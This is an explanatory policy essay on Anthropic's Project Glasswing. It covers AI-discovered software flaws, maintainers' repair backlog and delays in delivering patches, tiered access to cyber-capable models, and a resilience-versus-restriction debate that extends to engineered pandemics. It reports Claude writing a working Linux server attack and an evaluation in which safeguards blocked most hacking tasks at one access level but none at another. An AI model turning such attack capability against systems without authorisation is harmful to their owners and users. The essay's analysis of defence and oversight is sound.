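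Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

VulnCheck could find only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, about a third of the 629 shown on the company's dashboard. The reason for the difference is unclear. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small part of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

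### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can search thousands of programs at once, but people still do most of the work that follows. An expert has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after outside review. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review.

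The maintainer then has to change the code without breaking the programs that rely on it. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already sorting through large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. In May, Anthropic said some had asked it to slow down. AI models can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites research showing that these patches can introduce new flaws, so someone has to review them.

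Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it is too low, because the project was six weeks old and a flaw that would take three months to fix could not yet have been counted.

Software then reaches users through intermediaries. Companies often run old versions of a program because upgrading might break something else, so an engineer has to rewrite the patch for each old version. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes a Red Hat executive who says that finding the flaws is only half the job and that the real work is rewriting the patches. Each company then has to test and install the patch.

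One Linux flaw shows how long a fix can take to reach users. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and Claude wrote a working attack that takes full control of some servers over the internet. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October by changing four lines of code. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, were still working on their own fixes. According to Hackaday, one researcher found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and had already seen strangers scanning the internet for targets.

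A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before. (Owners of the affected Linux servers could switch off the network feature while they waited, a partial defence that didn't depend on a patch.)

Flaws get fixed much faster when one organisation controls the whole process. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were faster because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

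### Repair compared with the interval

If open-weight models trail by 3 to 12 months, they will match Mythos Preview between July 2026 and April 2027, counting from its announcement. Open-source maintainers are fixing flaws far too slowly to finish by then. From 22 May to 2 November, they fixed 532 flaws, or about 23 a week, while Anthropic sent them about 149 reports a week. The number of reported but unfixed flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

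Even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws now, maintainers would need almost four years at that rate to clear the backlog. If half the reports turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, maintainers would still need almost two years. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But the recorded rate has risen only slightly, to about 26 a week since early September.

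At 23 fixes a week, delaying the spread of the capability by another six months would give maintainers time to fix about 590 more flaws, or 13% of the backlog. Doubling the rate of repair would achieve as much without any extra delay. Unless Anthropic reports fewer flaws, maintainers would have to work more than six times as fast to stop the backlog from growing. So it seems more useful now to pay for repairs than for finding more flaws. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

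The project is doing better than its backlog suggests, because fixing some flaws helps even if others remain. Each of Mozilla's 271 fixes protects Firefox users whether or not anyone fixes other software. Maintainers can also fix the most dangerous flaws first, and they seem to have done this. By 22 May, they had fixed 14% of the reported flaws rated high or critical (75 of 530), but only 2% of the rest (22 of 1,066).

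VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and so far knew of attacks using only two. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Another possible explanation is that the restriction worked, since Anthropic usually withholds details until maintainers have had time to release a fix, and attackers may not yet have had a model that could find the same flaws. If attacks on long-known but unfixed flaws rise soon after a comparable open-weight model appears, the second explanation will be more plausible.

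Other people are already finding some of the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in November, up from two in September, although much of that jump may come from Anthropic updating its ledger in large batches. If independent researchers can find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue, an attacker might too.

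In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security teams. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three levels of access. The first is for defensive work, the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and the third is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked 46 at the first level and none at the second, where the model completed 34. Wider access helps more defenders, but at the second level Anthropic depends mainly on checking who its customers are to prevent misuse.

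### Resilience or restriction

Project Glasswing restricted a model in order to strengthen defences. Many people think one of these deserves much more effort than the other.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. In their view, restricting powerful models to a few hands is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and leaves society fragile if a model gets out anyway. They would put defences close to the harm. A model that writes a polite business email cannot detect whether the sender is a criminal, but the receiving company's email filter can check the sender and the links.

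The experience with Glasswing partly supports them. Repairing software makes it safer against every attacker, including those who use no AI, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need access to such models. But Glasswing also shows that resilience can take years to build, even when a company gives defenders a list of the flaws, and restricting the model provided some of that time.

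*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes the slow timetable. If AI capabilities advance and spread within a few years, institutions that need decades to adapt will be too late. The objection is stronger for some harms than others, and an engineered pandemic is the hardest to build resilience against.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that vaccines would come too late if someone deliberately released a pandemic virus in several places. Health organisations aim to develop a vaccine against a new virus within 100 days. At the early growth rate of COVID-19 in England, infections would multiply roughly 200-million-fold in that time if nothing slowed them. Growth would slow as people stayed at home and the virus ran out of people to infect, but a great many would catch it, and some would die, before the first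 dose was ready.

Esvelt supports building resilience through better protective equipment and lamps that kill germs in the air, both of which could work against a virus nobody has seen before. He also wants to delay the spread of the knowledge needed to make such a virus, partly to allow time to put these defences in place.

Much of this disagreement depends on how people expect the first serious attack to unfold. A first attack on a software flaw usually harms some people and alerts everyone else, who can then install a fix. Resilience works well when societies can learn from small failures like this. A first attack with a contagious virus might itself be the catastrophe, as in the earlier case where people learn from wider use of a technology only when it is too late.

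They also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. A software company can use a model to look for flaws in its code before release, when no attacker has seen the code, and can later send a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Vaccine makers have to test, manufacture and deliver billions of doses, whereas an attacker needs only one virus that spreads. But the attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. If these are the main obstacles, an AI model that supplies only knowledge adds less risk, and the case for restricting it is weaker.

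The value of a restriction also depends on what people do while it lasts. Suppose a defence takes three years to build, and once a capability spreads there is a 2% chance of an attack each year. If work on the defence starts as soon as the first model exists and the capability spreads at once, the chance of an attack before the defence is ready is about 6%. If a restriction delays the spread by a year, the chance falls to about 4%. If nobody builds the defence, the restriction only postpones the risk by a year. The example shows why a restriction can be a useful complement to resilience, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it is a poor substitute.

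Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research chose to pursue both prevention and resilience. Their agenda, published in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control of AI systems. They added it because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They consider resilience essential for models whose parameters are already public.

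For incident response, the agenda recommends tools that help defenders more than attackers, faster patching of critical infrastructure, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. For biological threats, it recommends screening commercial DNA orders worldwide. Screening could stop an attacker who already has a capable model, while leaving students and doctors free to ask that model about viruses. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it restricts access to a material the attacker needs rather than to the AI.

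The contributors also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Similarly, research into automated checking and patching could shorten each repair in the open-source backlog, but the immediate need is for more people to review reports and fix code, and for money to pay them.
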